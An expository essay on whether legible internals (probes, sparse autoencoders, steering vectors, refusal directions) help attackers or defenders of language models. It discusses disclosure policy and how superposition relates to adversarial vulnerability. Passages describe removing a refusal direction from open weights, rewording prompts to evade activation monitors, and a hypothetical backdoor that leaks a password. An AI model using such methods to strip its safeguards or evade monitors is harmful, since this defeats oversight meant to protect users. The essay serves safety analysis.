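# Do legible internal representations make AI models easier to attack or easier to defend?

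## Legible representations and who can reach them

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers look for numbers inside a language model that represent something a person can name, such as the language of a text, its tone, or the model's tendency to decline a request. A representation is legible when people can locate, name and measure it. A developer who knows which numbers go with refusal can use them to monitor or strengthen it, while someone who wants the model's help with a crime can use them to try to weaken it. Which of them gains more depends a good deal on who has access to the representation.

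### Activations, features and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, each layer adds its result to a running total called the residual stream. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) express the activation at any layer as the initial encoding of the token plus everything the layers so far have added. Anything added at layer 10, whether by the layer or by a person, is therefore still there at layer 20 unless something cancels it.

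A feature is a property of the input, or of the planned output, that the model represents in its activations. The term is hard to define precisely. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and tentatively chose one. "Cat" and "car" seem to them to be features, and "cat plus car" a mixture of two, but it is surprisingly hard to say why.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature has a direction in this space, and its strength is how far the activation extends in that direction. The whole activation h is then roughly the weighted sum α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a feature's direction and each α is its strength. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept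 is represented this way, from a weak version, in which some are. They find good support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one, including features that lie on curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces.

An n-dimensional space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks built for the purpose, but Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

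### Tools for reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Whoever trains it needs labelled examples, such as activations from honest and dishonest statements. High accuracy proves that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues list claiming otherwise among the inappropriate uses of probing. A useful check is to train another probe on randomly assigned labels. If it does nearly as well, the original result means little.

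A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, give the recipe. An encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list f(x), almost all zeros, and a decoder rebuilds x from the few dictionary directions whose entries are not zero. Training minimises

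‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, the left-hand term is the error in rebuilding it, and the right-hand term is a penalty on the number of non-zero entries. Their dictionaries run from about 16,000 directions to about a million, and the training aimed for between 10 and 150 in use at a time. People, or other language models, then look at the texts that excite a given entry and write a label for it. Where labelled examples exist, a probe usually detects a known concept better than an SAE does. The attraction of an SAE is that it can turn up features that nobody thought to look for.

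Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector v, scaled by a strength α, so that an activation h becomes h + αv. Barez and colleagues give the example of a medical chatbot that tells a patient to go to hospital but backs down as soon as the patient objects. To counter this, engineers could average the model's activations over firm statements, subtract the average over conceding statements, and add the difference to its activations as it writes. This requires no retraining, but a vector extracted from one set of examples often works less well on related tasks, and there is no warning when it stops working.

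### A worked example in two dimensions

Take an invented model whose activations have only two numbers, and suppose that the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) goes with the feature "the user is asking for medical advice". This is a unit direction, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. A message comes in and produces the activation h = (2, 1). The strength of the feature is the dot product:

h · v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0

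A clinic that runs the model could use this number as a monitor's score and send a nurse every conversation that scores above 1.5. This message would go to the nurse, but a message with the activation (1, −0.5) would not, because it scores 0.2.

Adding 1.5 times v to the original activation gives (2.9, 2.2), whose score is 2.9 × 0.6 + 2.2 × 0.8 = 3.5, exactly 1.5 more than before. Subtracting 2 times v from the original instead gives (0.8, −0.6), whose score is zero. In general, (h + αv) · v = h · v + α, because v · v = 1. The rest of the activation doesn't change, since its component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is −1.0 in all three cases. The same vector is used to read the feature and to change it, so anyone who learns v for one purpose also has it for the other.

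Real models are messier. Suppose the model in our example also stores "the user is anxious" along the direction (0, 1), which is not perpendicular to v. Adding 1.5v then also raises the anxiety reading from 1 to 2.2. Superposition makes some overlap of this kind unavoidable. The vector itself may also be inaccurate. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out that a direction estimated from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that happen to occur alongside the intended one.

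Behaviour also changes nonlinearly with the score. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports effects that are roughly proportional to steering strength when it is small and taper off as it grows. Its explanation is that each unit of steering shifts the log-odds of a concept by a fixed amount. If that amount were 1, three successive units would raise the probability of a behaviour from 50 percent to 73, then 88, then 95 percent.

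The most serious complication is that the best vector for reading a concept may not be the best one for changing the model's behaviour. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) reports that Park and colleagues (2024) defined linear representation in two ways, one based on probing and the other on steering. The two definitions agreed only when a specially constructed inner product replaced the ordinary dot product. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) ties both to the model's distribution over answers, which probing reads and steering reshapes. On that account, what a direction predicts about a concept and how it affects behaviour both depend on how well people's labels match the structure of that distribution. Still, the double use is not limited to two dimensions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested selected single neurons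 in open-weight models in both roles. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually fell short of classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they did about as well as trained methods.

### Refusal, jailbreaks and attack success rate

In refusal training, developers train a chat model further, on examples or with rewards, so that it declines dangerous requests but still answers ordinary ones. The resulting tendency is spread somewhere through the model's weights (the fixed numbers it learned in training), and developers don't specify where. A refusal direction is a direction whose presence makes a chat model decline a request. Researchers have found such directions in a number of models, although Barez and colleagues caution that a direction can control refusal without being the only place where the model represents it.

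A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. Researchers usually measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that it gets the model to fulfil. The ASR depends on which requests the tester chose and who judged the answers, and even more on whether the attack was adaptive, meaning that its designer knew the defence and planned around it. A low ASR for attacks that predate a defence is therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

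### Three meanings of "legible"

People who call a model legible may mean that its internal structure is clean, that tools exist to read it, or that someone has published what those tools found. These properties are easy to confuse, but each can change without the others.

Developers can train a model to have clean internal structure. Barez and colleagues describe transformers trained so that most of their weights are exactly zero, which leaves much smaller and more readable circuits for any given task. These models perform worse, and the method is hard to scale beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, which is tiny by current standards.

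In the autumn of 2026, researchers disputed whether the neurons of ordinary models, the individual units inside their layers, are already clean. The standard view had been that a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things, and superposition was the leading explanation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread its classic evidence. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to the architecture, kept the size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 percent of them easy to interpret. A technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), described the neurons of language models as sparse, predictable and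 easy to describe concisely. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) had found neurons to be as sparse a set of features as those from SAEs. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons write into the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer.

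Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 320 of 4,096 neurons in the active parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raised an objection based on scale, after testing 23 open models with the same permitted rise in error. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Both sides can be right, since each neuron may be readable on its own even as the explanation of a whole answer grows longer in larger models.

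Whichever side of that argument is right, people have become better at reading language models' representations, while the representations themselves have become no cleaner. Gemma Scope 2 is an especially clear example. Google had already published the weights of Gemma 3, and in December 2025 it released SAEs for every layer of the models, at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The models did not change, but reading them became much cheaper for anyone without the budget to train SAEs. Tools also improve quickly. In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to read out the concepts that a model is poised to put into words. By October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) had a more reliable version, described in *Circuits Updates*, and they released the code.

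Access to findings is separate from access to the model or the tools. A company can build good tools for a closed model and keep everything it learns with them private. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) has a public demo where anyone can browse safety-relevant features of the largest Gemma 3 chat model. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to weigh the possible harm before publishing detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour, a decision that affects only access to the findings. It is uncertain how far a published finding carries over to other models. The same kinds of circuit recur across models, but there is less evidence that separately trained models share the same internal representations, and that evidence has proved fragile.

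### Who can do what

Knowing a direction is of limited use to someone who cannot access the activations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes levels of access with a scale borrowed from software security. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the inner workings, such as some activations or next-token probabilities. White-box access is full access, including the weights, the activations and the ability to train the model further. The three parties who matter most for attack and defence have either black-box or white-box access.

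| Who | Can read activations? | Can change activations or weights? | Can influence the model through text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user who only sends prompts | No | No | Yes, and in no other way |
| A person holding open weights | Yes, in their own copy | Yes, in their own copy | Yes |
| The developer of a closed model | Yes, including in the copy that serves the public | Yes, for all users at once | Yes |

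In the two-dimensional example, the prompt-only user chooses the words, which determine the activation (2, 1). The user cannot see the score of 2.0 or add 1.5v to the activation, and can change the score only by rewording the message.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, inspect and change. Anyone with a copy can do both things that v allows. They also decide whether to run a monitor, so the original developer's monitor gives no protection on a copy whose owner leaves it out. The developer of a closed model has the same powers over the copy that everybody uses. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) accordingly treats an owner examining its own system as the standard white-box investigator.

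Many people fall in between. A business that builds on another company's model typically sees the logs and the standing instructions but not the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside safety testers often get no more access than a user does. It proposes that companies let testers work with the internals through a controlled interface, without handing over the weights. Access can also change suddenly if a company publishes a model's weights or a thief copies them. People who could previously only send prompts can then read and change every activation in their own copy, and the developer cannot take that copy back.

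## The arguments for attackers and for defenders

Much of the disagreement over who gains from legible models rests on argument, often borrowed from older disputes about publishing software flaws. The first argument that legibility helps attackers is that a safeguard may be concentrated in one place. If a model declines dangerous requests because of a single direction in its internal representations, anyone who can find and remove that direction disables every refusal at once, whereas a safeguard with many independent parts would fail one part at a time.

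A concentrated safeguard has this weakness whether or not anyone can read it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), which draws lessons for AI from computer security, treats the flaw itself as the vulnerability, so hiding a flawed system leaves the flaw for somebody else to find. Legibility changes how soon people find it and how much skill they need. It may not change much for someone who has the weights, because they can use cruder methods. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that further training can bypass the built-in safeguards of an open-weight model. Locating a refusal direction then helps an attacker only by the effort it saves over further training. Refusal may also be less concentrated than the argument assumes, since the model may represent it in other places too.

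### A race to find flaws

Knowing which part of a model to target also reduces how much an attacker has to search. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) describes how this might work with circuits, which are groups of connected components that produce a behaviour. An attacker who knows which circuit leads to a harmful answer can target it, and a defender can use the same knowledge to protect it. The report leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more.

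A model from software security helps here. Härtig, Hamann and Roitzsch (2010), in *The Mathematics of Obscurity*, imagine attackers and defenders searching for the same flaw in rounds. In each round the attackers as a group find it with probability p and the defenders with probability q. Whoever finds it first wins. A tie goes to the attackers, who can get by with a rough exploit while the defenders still have to test and distribute a fix. A round therefore ends in a win for the defenders with probability q(1 − p) and for the attackers with probability p, and otherwise the race goes on. The defenders' overall chance is their share of the decisive outcomes:

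W = q(1 − p) / (q(1 − p) + p)

With p = 0.2 and q = 0.5, W is about 67 percent. Even if defenders were certain to find the flaw in the first round (q = 1), they would win only 80 percent of the time, because their chance of winning cannot exceed 1 − p.

If a legible representation doubles both sides' chances in each round, W in the example falls from 67 to 60 percent. But if the chances start out small, say 2 percent for attackers and 5 percent for defenders, doubling them lowers W only from 71.0 to 70.6 percent. Equal help for both sides therefore makes little difference when flaws are hard to find, but it hurts defenders when flaws are easy to find.

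The number of flaws matters more. Defenders must find every flaw before the attackers do, so if their chance of winning one such race is W, their chance of winning all the races for e independent flaws is Wᵉ. Härtig and colleagues work through a program with 15 security flaws and 500 attackers, in which each defender has a 0.005 percent chance per round of finding a given flaw. If the code is secret and each attacker is a tenth as likely as a defender to find the flaw, 8,774 defenders are enough for a 90 percent chance of winning all 15 races. If the code is public and each attacker is as likely as a defender to find the flaw, the attackers' combined chance is 2.47 percent per round. The defenders' chance of winning all 15 races then cannot exceed (1 − 0.0247)¹⁵, or about 69 percent, however many defenders there are.

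Language models surely have more than 15 jailbreaks. With 500 independent flaws, defenders who won each race 99 percent of the time would win them all less than 1 percent of the time. This is why the defenders' most ambitious argument is about classes of jailbreaks. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, observes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can discover a jailbreak only by running into it. He suggests that if they could see inside models, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically. Hundreds of separate flaws would then be instances of a few faults, and e would shrink. This argument depends on future tools and assumes that developers can repair a fault once they have found it. Härtig and colleagues' model omits the time needed to write and install a fix.

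### Whether anyone can repair a located fault

Barez and colleagues give an invented example of a possible repair. A web service runs a model with a backdoor that makes it reveal the administrator's password when a special token comes before a certain phrase. An engineer traces the association to one layer and changes a matrix there, so that the model stops writing instead of completing the phrase. Early editing methods of this kind considerably damaged the rest of the model, and newer ones do less damage. The same methods can insert false information as easily as they can remove a fault.

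Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, are pessimistic about repair in general. Software can be fixed by correcting the faulty lines and issuing an update, but they find nothing comparable for language models. Unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge, is not robust, and neither is a light round of extra safety training. A robust repair would probably require retraining the model, which is very expensive. Their assessment covers current tools, and they acknowledge that better ones could change it. Better interpretability might make targeted repairs possible, but even when a developer can locate a fault, removing it may leave other routes to the same behaviour.

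A repair also has to reach the copies that people use. A closed model's developer can repair it for everyone at once, but nobody can recall open weights, as Özcan and colleagues stress. Anyone who wants the unrepaired version of an open model can keep it, and even a perfect repair would protect only the users who install it.

The defenders' other main argument is that only the developer has access to the model's internals. In 2024 Anthropic reported that strongly activating one feature inside its model Claude overcame the model's safety training, but that users had no means of doing this. This advantage lasts as long as the company keeps the model's weights to itself. According to the research organisation RAND, a thief who obtained them could abuse the model almost without restriction.

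### What decides whether publication helps

Even if attackers and defenders have different access to models, they can read the same papers. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because it feared misuse. The company and its critics argued in terms borrowed from computer security, where researchers usually publish a software flaw after giving its maker time to fix it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined whether the comparison with computer security was sound.

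Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication adds little for attackers who would have found the knowledge themselves or obtained it from one another, or who cannot understand and apply it. It most helps people in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a finding but not to make it. The zone is different for a paper, its code and a set of trained weights. An original insight helps people who are nearly experts, whereas finished code helps people who could not have written it.

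For defenders, too, the benefit depends on what they already knew and can use, how many people start working on a solution because of the publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get that solution to everyone who needs it. These conditions favor defenders of software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher described a weakness that let anyone with an ordinary key to a building work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to give up master-keyed locks, which someone would have had to replace building by building.

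A published refusal direction for an open-weight model is more like the locks than like ordinary software, because the weakness is part of how the model works and updates won't reach copies whose owners want to keep it. Skilled attackers could find the direction without help, which limits the harm of publishing it, but a finished tool or an already edited model also lets people with no skill use it. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that the defenders are often large technology companies, which are likely to discover a relevant insight themselves. Among defenders, smaller firms that run open models and want to strengthen or monitor them may therefore learn the most from a published direction.

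A published method of monitoring a closed model does better on the same tests, because one company can install the monitor centrally and most attackers cannot see the activations it reads. The main worry is what Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability, or how easily defensive knowledge becomes offensive. Their example is Grover, a University of Washington system that wrote artificial news articles and could also detect them. When the detector filtered Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector trained on many of them. Shevlane and Dafoe count this as a reason against making detectors freely available. The same concern arises with probes, and a developer could respond by publishing how it trains them but keeping the trained probe private.

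Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason is that AI can exploit social habits, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. They expect such weaknesses to be harder to patch than software on average, though they expect some remedy in many cases. This reason doesn't apply to attacks on a model, because its weights are digital and its developer can change them. The pessimistic conclusion still holds for open weights, because repairs are weak and old copies survive, but it does not follow for a closed model.

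Hobbhahn, in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, reaches a more cheerful conclusion about a different balance. He borrows the idea of a defender's advantage from biosecurity, where a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without anyone having to create a dangerous virus first. In his version, defence means alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, and offence means making the systems more capable. He gives six reasons why interpretability favours alignment:

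- A good tool is useful for alignment immediately, whereas turning its findings into a more capable model takes further work.
- It does not require new capabilities, since researchers can study small models as well as large ones.
- Researchers can use it before they deploy a model.
- Lessons from one kind of network often carry over to others.
- If people automate the tools, they might be fast enough to catch dangerous circuits during training, though he is unsure of this.
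- Alignment probably needs a detailed understanding of models, while capabilities can advance by trial and error.

An interpretability method could pass all six tests and still help someone strip a model's safeguards. Some of the reasons still apply when the question is about attack and defense. For instance, studying a model before deployment gives its developer a head start over every attacker. Generality helps both attackers and defenders. Immediate usefulness can even favor attackers, because removing a refusal direction takes little further work once it has been located. Hobbhahn warns that understanding one specific phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, and a refusal direction is a very specific phenomenon.

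Barez and colleagues call interpretability inherently dual-use, since the vectors that suppress harmful behaviour can also induce it. They expect that attackers who know a model's refusal circuit or a monitor's features may find inputs that do not activate that circuit or those features. They want researchers who discover a failure in a deployed model to work with its developer on a fix before publishing. They also want developers to combine several independent safeguards of different kinds and test them against adversaries who know exactly how the safeguards work. But they argue that the risk does not justify restricting interpretability research, because openness lets outsiders replicate results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden.

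Fixing a flaw before publishing it is a good policy for closed models. For open weights, it helps only with models that the developer hasn't released yet. Publishing less would slow some attackers, but it would also leave people who run open models honestly with less information.

### Secret designs and secret keys

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon later put the rule as "The enemy knows the system being used". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* traces computer security's distrust of secret designs back to this rule. The distrust also has practical grounds, because people who rely on a hidden design tend to feel safer than they are and lose the help of outsiders who would have found its mistakes. Secrecy can still slow an attacker down when added to a sound design.

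On this view, a safeguard is poor if it works only while nobody knows where the model represents refusal. A developer should assume that attackers have read every paper on refusal directions, and ask what still stops them. With a closed model, they can't read the activations or edit the weights. The secret weights are somewhat like a cryptographic key, the one part of a cipher that its users keep secret. They are less effective in that role because a cryptographer can easily replace a leaked key, while a company has to train another model to replace a leaked one.

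Attackers can also learn about a defence by sending prompts. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, Swire (2004) tries to explain why soldiers value secrecy and programmers distrust it. He argues that a hidden minefield works well against the first attack, but secrecy is far less effective against people who can easily probe a defence many times and learn from each attempt. Firewalls, mass-market software and public chatbots all face such attackers. A developer that keeps its monitor secret should therefore expect attackers to gradually learn how it works, at a rate that depends on how much the chatbot's responses reveal.

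The comparison with cryptography fails for open-weight models. Kerckhoffs's enemy captures the machine but cannot read the messages without the key. A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the whole safeguard, with no key held back, and can rewrite it. Altering a captured cipher machine would not reveal other people's messages, but an altered model is what this attacker wants. Kerckhoffs's rule requires a system to stay secure in enemy hands, and nobody has shown how to achieve that for refusal in open-weight models. One defence tries to restore a secret by making a tampered model give fluent but partly wrong answers. Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, evaluated it against attackers who had no independent source of verified information.

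Openness should at least lead more people to look for faults. This works in open-source software because programmers write code for other people to read. Zingg and colleagues argue that it works poorly for language models because reviewers can't clearly trace a model's behaviour to its weights. Legible representations would make some of that tracing possible. They would make an open model easier to inspect, but also easier to tamper with. An organisation choosing a model to install could benefit from the inspection even if nobody could repair the copies already in circulation.

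### Signals and safeguards

People can locate both signals and safeguards inside a model, and the arguments so far don't distinguish between them. A model's record that a request is harmful is a signal, which someone has to read and act on, while the mechanism that makes the model refuse is a safeguard that works by itself until someone removes it.

In another invented model, each activation has two numbers, the strength of the harmfulness direction and the strength of the refusal direction. The model declines a request when the second number is above 1, and its developer runs a monitor that raises an alarm when the first is above 2. A dangerous request produces the activation (3, 2), so the model declines it and the monitor raises an alarm.

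A person with the weights subtracts 2 from the second number, which gives (3, 0), and the model complies. The first number still indicates harm, but this person's copy has no monitor to detect it. A user with only prompts cannot change the numbers directly and has to reword the request. If the new wording produces (3, 0.5), the model complies but the developer's monitor catches the request. If it produces (1, 0.5), the model complies and the monitor misses it. How much the monitor adds depends on how often a wording that weakens refusal also hides the harm.

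Wording that hides a request's harm from the model may often spoil the answer too, because the model has to work out what the request is about to answer it usefully. This cannot hold for every request, since a request may be harmful because of facts about the user that the model never learns.

A monitor learns much less from reading the refusal direction than from reading the harmfulness signal, because a refusal is already visible in the text. Developers can strengthen a refusal mechanism once they have located it, but someone with the weights can delete it. A legible refusal mechanism therefore helps whoever can edit the model, whereas those monitoring the model benefit from a legible harmfulness signal.

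Whether a model's harmfulness signal is also a safeguard depends on how the model is built. It would be one if refusal simply followed from the signal, because someone editing the model could then disable refusal by erasing the signal. Researchers have found evidence that some models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, but refusal could still follow from the harmfulness signal in those models.

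The distinction also eases a dilemma that a commenter raised on an online forum after researchers had described the refusal direction. The commenter thought the discovery put interpretability at odds with safety from malicious users. The only fix the commenter could think of was to contrive some pressure during pretraining, the long first stage of training, to make the model muddle the direction. That would destroy one of the few insights anyone had into how the model works. Another participant suggested concluding instead that open weights are a terrible idea above a certain level of capability. A developer might be able to avoid choosing between interpretability and safety by muddling refusal, as some defences try to do, and leaving harmfulness readable. This would keep the more useful reading and give up the more dangerous one. Muddling would still not protect against further training,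 which does not depend on finding a direction.

### Predictions for each kind of access

These arguments lead to different expectations for the prompt-only user, the person with open weights and the developer of a closed model.

| Who has access | If harmfulness is legible | If refusal is legible |
|---|---|---|
| A user with only prompts | Loses ground to the developer's monitor, and recovers some by probing it | Gains a little from published findings, if they carry over to the model in question |
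| A person with open weights | Gains little as an attacker, but can run a monitor as an honest operator | Gains a cheaper way to remove refusal |
| The developer of a closed model | Gains a monitor that covers all users | Gains a way to strengthen refusal, and loses exclusive control if someone steals the weights |

Each prediction could be wrong. The one about users who can only send prompts would fail if monitors that read activations were as easy to evade as filters that read only text, or if rewording a request to avoid refusal also regularly hid its harm.

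It is unclear how much legibility adds to the advantage attackers already get from open weights. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers from the university, the non-profit FAR.AI and elsewhere found that people could tamper with all 21 open-weight models they tested, despite the safeguards. This confirms that holding the weights helps attackers, but it does not show that legible refusal is the cause, because a model with an unreadable safeguard might have given way to further training just as easily. A better test would compare models that differ in how easily people can locate refusal, and measure how hard it is to remove by targeted editing and by further training. If making refusal harder to locate hindered editing but further training remained easy, legibility would matter mainly to attackers who lack the data,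 money or skill to train.

The argument that legibility helps developers depends on their being able to repair a fault as well as see it. It would be much weaker if strengthening a direction they had located in the model's representations stopped known jailbreaks but not new ones, or made the model refuse harmless requests.

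## Toy models and image classifiers with more or fewer mixed features

The arguments so far concern who gains from reading a model's structure, but the structure itself may also affect how easy the model is to attack. If overlapping features are easy to set off by mistake, a network with less superposition should be harder to fool, even if nobody looks inside it. Making a model more legible would then also give it some protection. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on toy models, whose features they choose, and on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes.

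An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, but a person would still get it right. In a photograph, the alteration can be too faint to see. A network is robust if such alterations rarely change its answer. Researchers have known about adversarial examples for more than a decade but still disagree about why they exist.

### How small overlaps add up

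Write an activation h, as before, as a sum of feature directions v, each of length 1 and multiplied by a strength a. Reading a target feature t from it then gives:

vₜ · h = aₜ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vₜ), summed over all the other features i

The first term is the right answer, and the sum is interference from the other features. If all the directions were perpendicular, every dot product in the sum would be zero, but in superposition they can't all be perpendicular.

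Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are present at once, and positive and negative overlaps partly cancel. A network can also learn to set readings below a threshold to zero.

In an invented network, 20 features each overlap the target feature by 0.1, some positively and some negatively, and the detection threshold is 0.3. An ordinary input without the target contains two of the 20 at strength 1. The interference is at most 0.2, so the network correctly treats the target as absent. An attacker then starts with an input that has none of these features and changes each of the 20 by 0.2, upwards where the overlap is positive and downwards where it is negative. All the interference is now positive and adds up to 20 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is over the threshold, so the network detects the target even though it is absent. If the 20 changes had random signs, the interference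 would mostly cancel, and its total size would typically be about 0.2 × 0.1 × √20 ≈ 0.09.

The problem grows with the number of overlapping features. With 2,000 of them, a change of only 0.002 in each produces the same error of 0.4, and the total change, measured as vector length, is a tenth as large. If an attacker raised the target feature itself, the input would actually contain that feature, and detecting it would be correct.

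### Networks whose features are known

Elhage and colleagues proposed this argument in 2022 and tested it in the toy models they had used to demonstrate superposition. Each model is trained to compress a list of feature strengths into a layer with fewer dimensions and then reconstruct the list. The researchers controlled superposition by varying sparsity, the probability that a feature is absent from an input. Rare features seldom interfere with each other, so a model trained on sparser inputs represents more of them. When alterations were limited to a tenth of the average size of an input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, because some convincing explanations do not involve it.

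Gorton and Lewis (2025) extended this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained 30 toy models, each with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and varied how often each feature was present, from every input to a tenth of inputs. Under attacks like those of 2022, the number of features a model represented per dimension had a correlation of about 0.99 with its vulnerability.

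With a more conventional attack, vulnerability still rose overall but dipped markedly where the models stored their features in antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. A plausible reason is that each feature in a pair overlaps with only one other, so an attacker cannot combine many small overlaps. The overlap is also negative, and the toy model's last step turns negative values into zero.

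They then ran the experiment in reverse, training models on equal parts ordinary and altered inputs, a method called adversarial training. At the same sparsity, these models were less vulnerable and stored fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In one pair they compared closely, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary model as in the robust one. But when Elhage and colleagues had briefly tried something similar, they needed alterations 80 percent as large as the input to eliminate superposition completely.

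Gorton and Lewis's robust models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. Together with the dip, this suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a simple example with three classes in two dimensions, where only the direction of the third class changes. Class 1 has the direction v₁ = (1, 0) and class 2 has v₂ = (0, 1). Evidence for class 3, which has the direction v₃, shifts the choice between the other two in proportion to v₃ · (v₂ − v₁). If v₃ is (0.71, 0.71), this product is zero, and evidence for class 3 does not affect that choice. If v₃ is (0.71, −0.71), the product is about −1.4, and the same evidence shifts the choice strongly.

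In their main toy experiment, a network had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence. The researchers varied the number of classes and the number of dimensions available to represent them. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the networks still classified correctly under attack.

| Size of the layer | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
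|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | 98.7 | 75.8 | 31.0 | 11.1 |
| Five dimensions | 92.0 | 87.2 | 59.0 | 33.5 |

More classes also make the task harder, which might account for some of the fall. But the added difficulty can't explain the whole drop, because a network with ten classes in five dimensions scored 87.2 percent, while one with only eight classes in two dimensions scored 11.1 percent. When every class had its own dimension, all 1,000 attempts to change a network's answer without changing the correct answer failed.

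This experiment is also relevant to attacks on models whose internals the attacker can't see. Stevinson and colleagues tried alterations designed for one network on other, separately trained networks. Five percent of the alterations worked on another network when nothing in the data favoured a particular arrangement of features, compared with 98 percent when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. An attacker might therefore learn something about a closed model from an open one with similar training data, although the toy networks also shared a task and a design.

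### What a network gives up

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition because the network drops the features that an attacker can easily disturb, and the remaining features need less overlap. To test this, Elimadi used the same kind of toy model but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6, to represent robust features, and the values of the other 70 by 0.2, to represent non-robust ones. At all four sparsity levels tested, adversarial training made the model drop exactly the 70 non-robust features. At the two highest levels, a model with ordinary training dropped none.

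The match is perfect partly because the experiment's setup favored it. Strong features account for nearly all of an input's size, so the alterations, which were a tenth as large as the average input, had a size of roughly 1. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so an attack could completely overwhelm any of them. The sparsity levels also came from a narrow range that Elimadi chose because adversarial training consistently removed extra features there. Real features do not divide so neatly into strong and weak groups, and the model's task was to rebuild its input rather than classify it.

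Even so, the result shows how a network can become less legible as its superposition decreases. Elimadi's robust model has less superposition because it represents fewer features, and no one could monitor the 70 missing features by reading its representations. The model still has some superposition, since it holds 30 features in 20 dimensions.

### Image classifiers

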